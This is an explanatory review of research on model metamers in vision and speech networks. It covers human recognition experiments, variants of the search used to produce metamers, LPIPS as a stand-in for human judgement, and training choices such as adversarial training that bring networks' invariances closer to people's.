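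People took part through an online labour platform, so the researchers screened them for attention. Participants first had to name at least 7 of 12 practice items correctly, a mixture of ordinary pictures and metamers. During the main experiment, they also had to identify at least 15 of 16 pictures that were copies of the icons. Of the 417 people who began one of the study's 12 picture experiments, 270 met both requirements. The screening probably favoured people who were good at recognising metamers, which makes poor results more convincing.

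The first experiment had 22 participants and five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S has feedback connections inspired by the brain, and its designers named its stages after areas of the visual cortex. Because the experiment covered 36 network stages as well as ordinary photographs, each participant saw about ten pictures per condition.

Human accuracy fell for metamers from the late stages of all five networks and was close to chance (1/16, or 6.25%) for those from the last stages. Many of these metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as the original photographs because the design required it, so the finding is how much less accurate people were.

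Feather and colleagues plot the accuracy at each stage and test the difference between people and networks statistically. For each participant, they ran the network on the same metamers the person had seen and compared the answers. The difference was significant for every network (p < 0.0001), and so was its dependence on the stage.

A second experiment, with 21 participants, tested whether much more training data would help. Two of its five networks came from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. Another two were trained on 940 million pictures with hashtags and then on ImageNet. The fifth was a large vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how information from each patch should affect the others. It was first trained on about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 categories.

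People again recognised fewer metamers at late stages, and the gap between people and networks was significant for all five. For CLIP, the researchers tested only the part that processes pictures, because they could not make metamers from its classifier. The large transformer classified 84.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet, but neither greater accuracy nor more data was enough to eliminate the gap.

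People could average near 6.25% even if the metamers contained usable information about the category, for example if they consistently called cats dogs and dogs cats. To check for this, the researchers pooled the answers of 104 people from all the experiments that included the standard AlexNet or ResNet50. They repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared which categories each half confused. For late stages, the two halves agreed no more than expected by chance, so people were probably guessing.

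Longer viewing might have helped somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have closed the gap, because the researchers could inspect the metamers for as long as they liked and many still looked like noise to them. Separate experiments in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that metamers from late layers of single networks are unrecognisable.

### Two speech networks

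The speech experiment followed the same plan with two networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50. Both first convert a sound into a cochleagram, a table of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment, with a frequency scale modelled on the human ear. The table for a two-second clip has 211 frequency channels and 390 points in time. CochCNN9 processes this table in nine further stages, and CochResNet50 uses the ResNet50 design.

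CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 had both learned to identify the word in the middle of a clip from 793 options. Their training clips often included background sounds at various volumes. On similar test clips, CochCNN9 identified 66.7% of the words and CochResNet50 identified 86.8%.

The researchers made metamers from 400 clean recordings, each with a different word in the middle. The search again began with white noise, this time as a sound wave. Participants listened to a clip and typed the middle word, choosing from matching entries that appeared as they typed. This is a fair counterpart to the networks' task, which also required identifying only the middle word.

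Twenty people completed the experiment after a headphone check and a practice round. Their accuracy fell markedly for metamers from the late stages of both networks, and these metamers sounded like noise. The difference between people and networks was significant for both networks (p < 0.0001).

The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so their scores aren't comparable. A person who guesses among 793 words is right about 0.13% of the time, which hardly raises the speech scores. With 16 pictures, guessing can add several percentage points. The speech task itself was not too hard, since people in the lab correctly identified 86.3% of ordinary speech clips.

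The failure occurred in both vision and hearing, so it is less likely to be due to something peculiar to photographs. However, two speech networks are a small sample, and they share the same cochleagram stage, training data and task.

### What a failure rules out

Let h(x) be the name that a person gives to the input x, and let m(x) be its representation at some stage of a network. If that stage held everything the person's answer depends on, there would be a function g such that

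h(x) = g(m(x))

Two inputs with the same representation would then always get the same name, whatever g was. But people call a photograph of a goldfinch a bird and cannot name its late-stage metamer, so no such g exists. This rules out every possible way of getting people's answers from the stage, including ways that the network doesn't use. Feather and colleagues therefore say that a network that fails the test cannot be a correct description of human perception.

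The argument is exact only if the representations are identical. If they match only approximately, some function might still magnify the small remaining difference into a different answer. But that function would have to react strongly to differences much smaller than those between unrelated pictures, so it is an implausible account of how people recognise things.

A failure to recognise a metamer doesn't show that the brain lacks the features at that stage of the network. People may use those features together with other information, n(x), so that h(x) = g(m(x), n(x)). The metamer then keeps m(x) but changes n(x), which changes the person's answer.

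An older model of hearing uses filters that measure how quickly a sound varies over time and across frequencies. Its last stage averages the power of each filter over the whole clip. This discards the order of events, so "pat" and "tap" would be much more alike at this stage than they sound. Feather and colleagues tested metamers of speech from this model on 20 people. The listeners could recognise metamers that matched the model's responses before the averaging, but not those that matched only after it.

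Yet there is considerable evidence that people use time averages when they listen, plausibly for steady sounds such as rain. The failure shows only that averages are not enough for recognising words.

Twenty people also tried to recognise metamers from HMAX, the hand-designed vision model, and those from its last stage were about as unrecognisable as the deep networks' metamers. The problem therefore isn't specific to networks that learn from examples. However, with a trained classifier added to the last stage, HMAX identified only 6.1% of ImageNet pictures and the hearing model only 5.7% of words. Their metamers may be unrecognisable because these models lose information that anyone would need for the task. That explanation doesn't work for ResNet50 or CochResNet50, which perform their tasks well.

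One might object that the test is unfair because the metamers are so unlike natural pictures. Many different networks could handle ordinary photographs well, and the training data doesn't determine how they should respond to patterned noise. Feather and colleagues agree that the discrepancy is unsurprising from this point of view, but reply that some changes to training and architecture made metamers easier to recognise, so a network that handles photographs well need not differ from people by this much.

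The objection is more relevant to practical use, because a system's failure on noise may never matter if it only receives ordinary photographs. The failure is still relevant to whether the network recognises objects as people do, even if it appears only on artificial inputs.

### What passing leaves open

A network that copies its input passes because its representation is m(x) = x, so h(x) = g(m(x)) holds if g is the person's own judgement h. Such a network doesn't explain recognition, because all the recognition happens in g. Passing shows only that a stage has kept the information people need to name the input.

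Early layers pass largely because their metamers are nearly copies of the originals. The reversible network built by Jacobsen and colleagues should also pass at every hidden layer if the match is exact, since only the original picture produces exactly those activations. It would fail at the final 1,000 class scores, where Jacobsen and colleagues found pictures of one object with the scores of another.

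Some late-stage metamers from modified networks clearly differ from the original, but people still recognise the object. This is a more informative way to pass, because the network has discarded a good deal of information and kept what people need. Feather and colleagues suggest adding the classical test to separate the two kinds of success. If people can name a metamer but can also tell it apart from the original, the stage has done more than copy its input.

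The test also cannot reveal the opposite mismatch, where people ignore a change but the network does not. A network that copies its input passes, even though any noise changes its representation. This mismatch matters just as much for robustness, and researchers need adversarial examples or ordinary corruptions to test for it.

Like the copying network, however, the brain may keep information that it doesn't need to name an object or word. Feather and colleagues raise the possibility that it keeps the pose of an object or the identity of a speaker but represents this information separately from the object or word. For example, suppose one number encodes the word and another encodes the speaker. A listener can identify the word from the first number alone, so the answer is the same for every speaker even though the full representation changes. Training a network only to name words doesn't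 reward it for keeping the second number. Training networks on several tasks at once might lead them to keep such information, but whether this would make their metamers recognisable is an open question.

### Why brain recordings give a different answer

Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well it predicts brain activity. They show the same pictures to the network and an animal, then fit a linear formula that predicts the animal's neural responses from the network's activations. When Feather and colleagues ran their first picture experiment, its five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on one such benchmark. Even the highest-ranked networks had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise.

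The researchers also compared the two measures across 26 vision networks, some with modified training or architecture. For each of four areas of the macaque visual cortex, they took each network's stage that best predicted the neural responses and compared its benchmark score with how well people recognised its metamers. In the two higher areas, stages that predicted better tended to have somewhat more recognisable metamers, but no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests.

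The results were similar for hearing, based on brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 natural sounds. Across 17 speech networks, the correlation between how well a network predicted brain responses and how well people recognised its metamers was −0.06 for the whole auditory cortex. It was 0.58 in a region that responds to speech, where measurement noise would limit even a perfect relationship to about 0.78. This correlation was also not significant (p = 0.08 after correction), but with only 17 networks, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

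Jones's ear and tail networks suggest why the measures can diverge. A network that detects only cats' tails could accurately predict a neuron that responds to cats' ears, because ordinary photographs of cats usually show both. The linear formula can also give zero weight to activations that don't help the prediction, so features that the brain lacks do little to lower a network's prediction accuracy. A metamer of the tail network needs only a tail, so the ear neuron might not respond to it.

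## How much does the result depend on how the test inputs are made?

The metamers that people failed to recognise came from a search that starts from noise and only matches the network's activations. Other researchers have inverted the late layers of similar networks and obtained pictures that do resemble the original. Nanda and colleagues attribute this difference to how the searches were done. Mahendran and Vedaldi, and later Olah and coworkers, steered their searches towards natural-looking pictures, while Feather and colleagues deliberately did not. If this explanation is right, the same network can seem to share people's invariances or not, depending on how the search is done.

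### Three versions of the search

Each search changes the picture x′ to lower the loss

L(x′) = ‖m(x′) − m(x)‖ / ‖m(x)‖ + λ R(x′)

The first part measures how much the two representations differ, relative to the length of the original one. R is a score for something about the picture other than how well the representations match, and λ sets the weight of that score. In the plain version, R is zero.

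The natural-looking version favours pictures that are smooth like photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi's R penalises large pixel values and total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers blurred the picture before each step. Nanda and colleagues tried several such methods, but their reported scores come from a slightly different one, which randomly changes the colours, size and rotation of x′ at each step and requires the altered picture to match the original's representation. They chose it because it gave the best-looking pictures, so its scores are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

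The adversarial version, their own proposal, uses R(x′) = −LPIPS(x′, x). LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two pictures by comparing their activations in the early layers of an image classifier, with the comparison fitted to people's judgements of similarity. The minus sign makes the loss fall as this distance grows, so the search favours pictures that the network represents like x but a person would see as different.

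The earlier example of a network that reads only the first of three numbers shows how much this choice can matter. The original was (5, 5, 2), and the plain search ended at (5, 8, 3). A search that also penalises differences between neighbouring numbers ends at (5, 5, 5), which matches the original's second number only because the original's first two numbers happened to be equal. If the numbers run from 0 to 10, an adversarial search pushes the last two away from the original's and ends at (5, 10, 10). The network represents all three results identically, so they differ entirely because of the search.

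### How to score the resemblance

Many earlier studies relied on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. Nanda and colleagues wanted a score that others could reproduce and that didn't require people to choose among 1,000 class names. If d is the perceptual distance between two pictures and x₀ is the random start, their score is

Alignment = (number of generated pictures with d(x′, x) < d(x′, x₀)) / (number of generated pictures)

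In the version for people, called a two-alternative forced choice, a participant sees x′ and chooses whether it looks more like x or x₀. If a network's metamers still look like the starting noise, participants choose x₀ and the network scores 0%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

A network could get a high score even if its generated pictures show the wrong object. If the original shows a dog and the generated picture shows a truck, most people would probably still say that the truck looks more like the dog photograph than like static, so the network would pass. This is a particular problem for the natural-looking version, which favours photograph-like pictures whether or not they show the right object.

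The researchers also used a matching task that avoids this weakness. Participants saw three original photographs and matched each generated picture to one of them, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. A harder version for ImageNet used three similar photographs, chosen using existing human judgements of similarity. Each survey covered 100 pictures and had three participants.

### What the three versions give

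The researchers replaced the participants with LPIPS for most of their results. The table gives the alignment scores for the second-to-last layer of some of their networks.

| Dataset and network | Training | Plain | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Standard | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Adversarial | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | Adversarial | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
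| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Adversarial | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Standard | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Adversarial | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Adversarial | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

The first row shows the conflict in the literature. The plain search finds no invariances that a standard ResNet18 shares with people, but the natural-looking version finds some. The choice of search also affects comparisons between networks. Adversarially trained InceptionV3 is 40 percentage points behind ResNet18 in the plain version but only 14 behind in the natural-looking one.

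Nanda and colleagues conclude that the natural-looking version overestimates alignment. The CIFAR-10 results fit that conclusion, but the scores of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks hardly changed. Even on CIFAR-10, the difference between 63% and 79% for ResNet18 is weak evidence, because the paper gives two other plain scores, 87% and 76.5%, for adversarially trained ResNet18 networks on the same dataset. The increases for InceptionV3, VGG16 and the standard networks are more convincing.

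A more basic reason to distrust a good result from the natural-looking version is that the search could in principle recover the original input. For any network, the original looks natural and matches its own representation, so a search with a strong enough preference for natural pictures could return it, even if the network's other metamers all look like static. That picture would be easy to recognise but would not show anything about what the network ignores.

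The researchers also used random noise as the original, which shows how the preference for natural-looking pictures affects the result. The version with this preference failed to reconstruct the noise because it removes the fine detail that noise consists of. The plain version still worked for some networks. With one kind of noise, people judged the generated picture to be closer to the original noise than to the starting picture in 94% of cases for the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet50 and 69% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 DenseNet121. The poor reconstructions from the natural-looking version therefore don't show that these networks had lost the detail.

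### Can LPIPS stand in for people?

The accuracy of the scores in the table depends on how closely LPIPS matches human judgment. Nanda and colleagues tested this by giving people and LPIPS the same two tasks with pictures from the plain search. The results for the adversarially trained networks are below.

| Network | Two-choice: people | Two-choice: LPIPS | Matching: people | Matching: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
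| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 91.8% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 82.0% | 54.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 38.8% | 4.0% | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 99.5% | 53.6% | 99.5% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 95.5% | 59.4% | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 93.2% | 53.4% | 96.0% | 65.3% |

For standard networks, neither people nor LPIPS scored above 10% on the two-choice task. LPIPS therefore separates most adversarially trained networks from standard ones well. The exception is VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Its LPIPS score was 4%, close to those of the standard networks, although people chose the original for 39% of its pictures.

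LPIPS gives adversarially trained networks lower scores than people do, and the gap is largest on ImageNet. People almost always thought ResNet50's pictures looked like the originals, while LPIPS scores matched their judgment in about half the cases. This may be because these pictures contain faint leftover noise that affects LPIPS more than it affects people.

The researchers say that LPIPS ranks networks in a similar order to people. On the two-choice task, this is true of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks but not of the ImageNet ones, where LPIPS puts VGG16 first and people put ResNet50 first. The human order on ImageNet isn't well established, because all three networks scored above 90% and the task is too easy to rank them. The order also changes between tasks. People ranked VGG16 above ResNet18 on the two-choice task, below it in ordinary matching, and above it again in hard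 matching, by 90.7% to 87.8%.

The researchers averaged four versions of LPIPS, based on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, each with and without fitting to human judgements. Although LPIPS was the stand-in for people, two of the four versions were therefore not fitted to human judgements. The scores also varied widely between versions. For the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet50, the plain score of 51% has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the four.

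These problems matter most for the adversarial version, because Nanda and colleagues state that people judged only pictures from the plain search. The finding that nearly every network fails in the worst case therefore depends on LPIPS alone, which both guided the search and scored its results. LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and the search may exploit that network's peculiarities, so a picture could be far from the original according to LPIPS while a person still sees the same object. For ImageNet ResNet50, LPIPS missed almost half of the resemblances that people saw in pictures from the plain search, even though that search was not designed to mislead it.

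The researchers show examples from an adversarially trained ResNet50 that they describe as looking nothing like the original, so such pictures exist for at least some photographs. Nobody knows how often people would agree with the near-zero scores, but it would be easy to find out by repeating the same two tasks with the adversarial pictures, again with three participants per survey.

### Does smoothness make a standard network's metamers recognisable?

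Feather and colleagues suspected that standard networks might respond too strongly to fine detail. If so, a search that favoured smooth images could make their metamers as recognisable to people as those of adversarially trained networks. To test this, they searched for metamers of a standard AlexNet using Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness term and a second term to keep pixel values within range. Twenty people then classified the resulting images in the usual 16-category task.

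The added terms made the metamers significantly easier to recognise, but still harder than those made without the terms from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far harder than natural pictures. The terms initially left the pictures greyer than expected, so the researchers repeated the test with steps 16 times as large, to give smoothness the best chance of improving recognition, and reached the same conclusion.

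The added terms also made it harder to match the original's activations. With the highest of three smoothness weights, only 2 of the 400 metamers from AlexNet's first rectifier stage matched well enough to use. The researchers had to choose a separate weight for each stage, low for the early stages and higher for the late ones. Even then, the matches tended to be worse than without the terms.

Some of the gain in recognisability might therefore come from allowing a looser match, although the more obvious cause is that the terms remove noise. Feather and colleagues also object to such terms in principle, because the test should show whether the network alone has human-like invariances, and a preference for natural pictures adds knowledge that the network may lack. It also isn't clear what a suitable preference would be for sounds.

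The gap between standard and adversarially trained networks remained after this change to the search. This makes it one of the more dependable results in this area, though the test covered only one architecture and one kind of preference.

### A search that needs no gradients

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for a network's invariances without calculating how each pixel affects the activations. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, only needs to measure the activations for each picture it tries, so it could also work with recordings from an animal's brain.

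The pictures come from a generator, a separate network trained on natural images that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search tries 50 lists at a time, keeps the best and makes new variations of them, for up to 500 rounds. It ranks each picture on two goals. The picture should be as far as possible from a reference picture at a chosen stage of the network being tested (the "stretch"), and a chosen unit further along should respond as it did to the reference (the "squeeze"). In the main experiments, the unit was the output for one class, such as "cup". The search measured the stretch in the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.

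The choice of stage affected what changed in the pictures. Stretching the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, stretching the middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching the late layer produced different viewpoints or several copies of the object. The output unit tolerates all of these changes, but a search that measured distance at only one stage would have found only some of them.

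Tausani and colleagues made pictures from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50, using 120 photographs from 12 classes as references. They also made ordinary metamers of the same photographs. They then tested whether 12 other networks, six with standard training and six with adversarial training, could recognise the objects in each set. The table gives the average accuracy of these observer networks; guessing would give 8.3%. In each cell, the first figure is for standard observers and the second is for adversarially trained ones.

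| Source network and stage | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 100% / 99% | 40% / 22% |
| Standard, middle layer | 94% / 88% | 48% / 26% |
| Standard, late layer | 31% / 12% | 78% / 64% |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 100% / 99% | 84% / 94% |
| Adversarially trained, middle layer | 100% / 99% | 72% / 86% |
| Adversarially trained, late layer | 99% / 99% | 72% / 89% |

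With metamers, the standard network does much worse than the adversarially trained one at the late layer. With Stretch-and-Squeeze, that gap shrinks for adversarially trained observers and disappears for standard ones. The effect of depth in the standard network also reverses, with its late-layer pictures becoming the easiest to classify instead of the hardest.

However, the two columns measure different things. A late-layer metamer keeps the whole late-layer representation the same. A late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze picture changes that representation as much as possible and preserves only the response of one output unit, so it shows what the last few steps of the network ignore. The difference is clearest at the pixel level, where a metamer is a copy of the photograph, but a stretched picture may differ from it in almost everything except the response of that unit.

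Stretch-and-Squeeze also keeps the unit's response only roughly constant. When the researchers stretched the pixels on the adversarially trained network, the response fell by 34% on average. The reference in that test was an image designed to excite the unit as strongly as possible, so the response could still be strong after such a drop. In the main tests with such references, most of the resulting pictures still drove their units into the top 0.1% of responses to natural images. But the method didn't constrain the other output units, so the network might not assign the picture to the same class as the reference.

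The generator is probably another reason for the high scores, because it biases the search toward natural-looking pictures. Tausani and colleagues observe that the pictures lack the fine patterns usually found in images that excite a standard network's units, and they attribute this to the generator. But the generator can't fully explain the differences within the Stretch-and-Squeeze column, since the same generator made every picture.

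The standard network's metamers in this comparison may not be metamers in any useful sense, because the search evidently brought them hardly any closer to their originals than a different photograph of the same kind of object would be. Their late-layer representations were at an average distance of 357 from those of their originals, compared with 385 between two natural photographs of the same class. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The poor recognisability of the standard network's metamers still agrees with how people responded to Feather and colleagues' much closer matches, but the 31% and 12% aren't reliable measurements of what the late layer ignores.

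Twenty-five people also classified the Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures, each shown for 50 milliseconds. Overall, they recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures more often than the standard network's. As with the observer networks, the standard network's pictures were easiest at the late layer, while the adversarially trained network's became harder with depth. But when the source network had trained against changes within an ℓ∞ ball instead of an ℓ2 ball, similarly trained observer networks classified its late-layer pictures at least as well as those from other layers.

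The pixel-stretched pictures also contrast with those from the adversarial version of the search. Both methods push the picture away from the original, yet observers recognised most of the pixel-stretched pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet50. A change in brightness can add a lot of pixel distance without hiding the object, but it should add less LPIPS distance than losing the object would. The choice of distance measure therefore affects the outcome as much as the decision to push the picture away.

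### Which metamers does a search find?

A photograph can have an enormous number of metamers, and a search returns one of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample all metamers equally often. Even so, finding one unrecognisable metamer is enough to prove that the network ignores a change that people don't. But uneven sampling could affect how large the problem seems. If the search reaches unrecognisable metamers more readily in one network than in another, the networks' scores will differ even if both have the same proportion of such metamers. The researchers know of no reason to expect this, but also no clear way to rule it out.

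Results from the adversarial search suggest that the concern is real, at least for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 in the table scored 63% with the plain search and 0.3% with the adversarial one. Even if LPIPS exaggerates the drop, the network seems to have metamers that look wrong but that a search from noise seldom finds. Adversarial training may have removed some of these metamers or only made them harder for an ordinary search to find, and the plain score can't distinguish between the two. The near-zero scores of worst-case STIR leave the same uncertainty about comparisons between networks.

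Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain version for comparing networks because the adversarial version makes nearly all of them look equally bad and the natural-looking version adds a bias. That is a sensible choice for ranking networks, but the plain version is also biased, because its results depend on the starting picture and the path the search takes from there. The researchers report that the starting picture made little difference. But their scores for a second kind of starting noise come from the adversarial version, in which almost every network scores close to zero, so an effect of the starting picture would be hard to see.

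Sampling all metamers equally wouldn't solve the problem either. Almost every arrangement of pixel values looks like static, so if a network's metamers include static, a uniform sample would consist mostly of it. The network could then fail the test because of pictures that no camera would produce. Sampling metamers according to how likely they are to occur would better predict how the network will behave in use, and this is roughly what a generator of natural images is designed to do.

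### How close does a match have to be?

None of these searches achieves an exact match, so the results also depend on the tolerance δ, the largest relative difference between two representations that still counts as a match. A small δ doesn't guarantee a meaningful match. Suppose a layer represents a cat as (100, 2) and a dog as (100, −2), where the first number is 100 for every input. The two representations are 4 apart and each has a length of about 100, so their relative difference is 4%. With a δ of 5%, the dog would count as a metamer of the cat, although the second number distinguishes them.

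The random-pair baseline that Feather and colleagues used guards against this mistake, because unrelated pictures would also be about 4% apart in this layer.

Some networks have no exact metamers. The reversible network built by Jacobsen and colleagues gives every picture a different representation in its hidden layers, so with a δ of zero it ignores nothing there. But a reversible network can still come close to ignoring a change. For example, a layer might keep one number and multiply a second by 0.001. The inputs (3, 5) and (3, 9) would become (3, 0.005) and (3, 0.009), which differ by only about 0.1%. Anyone with enough numerical precision could recover the original inputs, but a later layer that is even slightly imprecise would not distinguish them. Whether such a network ignores a change therefore depends on the choice of δ.

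As with worst-case STIR, the added term can lead the search to an input that scores better on R but matches the original less closely. Nanda and colleagues report that all three versions gave representations very similar to the original's. A stricter comparison would fix the same mismatch for every version and repeat the test at several values. If the adversarial pictures became recognisable as the mismatch shrank, the near-zero scores would be partly due to loose matching. Pictures that stayed unrecognisable would show that the network ignores differences people can see.

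Tolerance is probably not the main issue for the plain search, because in experiments by Feather and colleagues, the quality of the match was only weakly related to which metamers people could recognise.

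## Which training and design choices bring a network's invariances closer to people's?

The plain search for metamers doesn't favour natural-looking pictures, so if people recognise one network's metamers more easily than another's, the difference probably comes from the networks. Feather and colleagues used this search to test a series of changes to training and architecture, with the same recognition tasks as before and about 20 people in each experiment. Nanda and colleagues compared more combinations of training choices, but scored most of them with LPIPS instead of human participants.

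Feather and colleagues plot recognition accuracy and report the size of each effect as partial η², which runs from 0 to 1:

partial η² = V_effect / (V_effect + V_error)

V_effect is the variation in scores that comes from the change being tested, and V_error is the unexplained variation. A high value means the change made a consistent difference across participants, but it doesn't measure how many percentage points accuracy rose.

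### Adversarial training

Adversarial training had the largest effect for image networks. Feather and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ResNet50 networks, with an ℓ2 radius of 3 and ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255, and two adversarially trained AlexNets. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the corresponding standard networks, with a partial η² above 0.85 for each.

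As a control, the researchers trained other networks on random perturbations of the same size, which did not bring the same benefit. Random perturbations typically affect a network much less than adversarial ones of the same size. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a random change with an ℓ2 length of 3 is spread over 150,528 directions. It typically moves the picture by only 3/√150,528, or about 0.008, along any given direction, including the one that would raise the network's error fastest. An adversarial change can put its whole length into that direction. The benefit evidently comes from training on changes to which the network is sensitive.

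People recognised metamers from the final stage of an adversarially trained AlexNet about as well as metamers from the third of eight stages in an AlexNet trained on random perturbations. They recognised the second network's final-stage metamers no better than chance. Late-stage metamers from every adversarially trained network were still harder to recognise than photographs.

The kind of norm ball seems to matter much less than whether the training is adversarial. In a pilot with ten people, Feather and colleagues compared a ResNet50 trained with an ℓ∞ ball to one trained with an ℓ2 ball. The difference between the networks in how recognition changed from stage to stage had a partial η² of only 0.10.

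Tausani and colleagues found a similar advantage for adversarial training. They generated images to excite one output unit, such as the one for "cup", as strongly as possible in a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. People classified the adversarially trained network's images about as accurately as photographs, but the standard network's much less accurately. These images aren't metamers, but the results also suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people use.

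A plausible explanation is that faint patterns can greatly change a standard network's representation. A search that starts from noise can then match the representation of a goldfinch photograph by adding a faint pattern, and the result still looks like noise. After adversarial training, the network responds less to such patterns, so the search has to make larger changes, which are more likely to include visible parts of a bird. This is probably only part of the explanation, because favouring smooth pictures during the search helped a standard AlexNet less than adversarial training did.

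### Where the perturbations enter a speech network

Feather and colleagues trained the speech networks CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 on adversarial changes to either the sound wave or the cochleagram. A cochleagram is a table of the energy at each frequency and moment that the network computes from the wave.

Adversarial training with perturbations to the sound waveform made metamers easier for people to recognise in four of five networks. The exception was a CochResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 perturbation radius of 1, whose metamers were no easier to recognise than the standard network's (P = 0.59). Training the same architecture with a radius of 0.5 did make its metamers easier to recognise, so a larger radius isn't necessarily better.

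For both architectures, perturbing the cochleagram during training worked better than perturbing the waveform. The partial η² was above 0.84 for the comparison with standard networks and above 0.19 for the comparison with networks trained on perturbed waveforms. Random perturbations of the same size again did not produce the benefit.

One possible reason is that distance between cochleagrams matches what people hear better than distance between waveforms does. Reversing the sign of every value in a recorded tone moves the waveform by twice its norm, but the tone sounds the same, and each frequency has the same energy at each moment. The reversed tone therefore falls inside a small ball around the original's cochleagram but outside a small ball around its waveform.

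However, a radius of 1 means something different for a waveform than for a cochleagram, so the better results may come partly from perturbations that were stronger or better suited to the network. Testing a wide range of radii for both would show whether the advantage depends on the radius chosen.

### Training without labels and with less texture

Training with labels might cause the mismatch, because a network that only has to name objects can discard everything else. Feather and colleagues tested this by making metamers from four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Training shows the network several versions of a picture, such as different crops, and rewards it for representing them similarly.

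Three of the networks (SimCLR, MoCo_V2 and BYOL) used the ResNet50 architecture, and the fourth, IPCL, used a modified AlexNet. At intermediate stages, the metamers of some networks were more recognisable than those of their supervised counterparts, but at the final stages recognition approached chance for all of them.

This failure is striking because the training explicitly rewards invariance to changes that people also tend to ignore. But a network that learns to ignore crops can still ignore other changes that people notice. SimCLR, MoCo_V2 and IPCL also learn to separate the representations of different photographs, which rules out some unwanted invariances. A patch of static can still share a photograph's representation, though, if static never appears in training.

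Networks often classify an object by its surface texture, while people rely more on its shape, so this bias was another possible reason their invariances differ. Geirhos and coworkers had reduced it with Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that gives photographs the textures of other images, which makes texture little help in identifying the object. ResNet50 and AlexNet trained on these pictures had metamers about as unrecognisable as those of the standard networks. The differences between the two kinds of training barely varied from stage to stage (partial η² of 0.011 for ResNet50 and 0.045 for AlexNet).

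In both cases, training away a known difference between networks and people made the networks more human-like in that respect but had little effect on the invariances that the training didn't target.

### Smoothing before subsampling

Changing the architecture can remove an unwanted invariance directly. Many networks shrink a layer by keeping only some of its values. Without smoothing first, this can make different patterns identical, an error called aliasing. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between bright and dark (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, the same as for a uniformly bright row. If the network averages each neighbouring pair first, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the bright row stays at 1, 1, 1. The stripes now match a uniform grey row, which is also how they look to a person from far enough away.

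LowpassAlexNet adds smoothing to AlexNet to reduce aliasing, which Feather and colleagues note that biological sensory systems also seem to avoid. They found that the smoothing made metamers from intermediate stages much easier to recognise, but hardly helped at the final stages. The remaining failure there must have some other cause. Combining smoothing with adversarial training could perhaps address both problems, but the experiment did not test this.

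### Residual connections, augmentation and contrastive loss

Nanda and colleagues recommend combining residual connections, adversarial training with an ℓ2 ball, and a self-supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of versions of one picture together and pushes those of different pictures apart. The evidence is strongest for adversarial training. Standard networks scored far below adversarially trained ones, and the TRADES and MART variants also gave high scores on most architectures.

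They also tested ordinary data augmentation, training on flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of the pictures. The table shows LPIPS alignment scores for adversarially trained networks with and without augmentation.

| Network | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with | CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 76.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 93.5% | 93.8% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
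| InceptionV3 | 24.3% | 12.3% | 69.3% | 84.8% |
| VGG16 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 58.8% | 46.3% |

Augmentation more than doubled ResNet18's score on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference to the same architecture on CIFAR-100. Most of the other differences are small compared with the disagreement among the four versions of LPIPS, which reached a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Augmentation also didn't replace adversarial training, as four standard CIFAR-10 networks trained with especially strong augmentation scored between 0% and 1%.

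The evidence that residual connections help comes mainly from CIFAR-10, where VGG16, which lacks them, scored poorly with every robust training method. VGG16 scored far higher on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it scored slightly above the two ResNets when measured with LPIPS. Nanda and colleagues say that the large differences between architectures on CIFAR-10 did not appear on the other two datasets. Residual connections are also not enough on their own, since people failed to recognise late-stage metamers from standard ResNet50 and ResNet101.

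Their contrastive networks used SimCLR with a ResNet18. In the adversarial version, an algorithm looks for a small change to each picture x that moves its representation g(x) as far as possible:

maximise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

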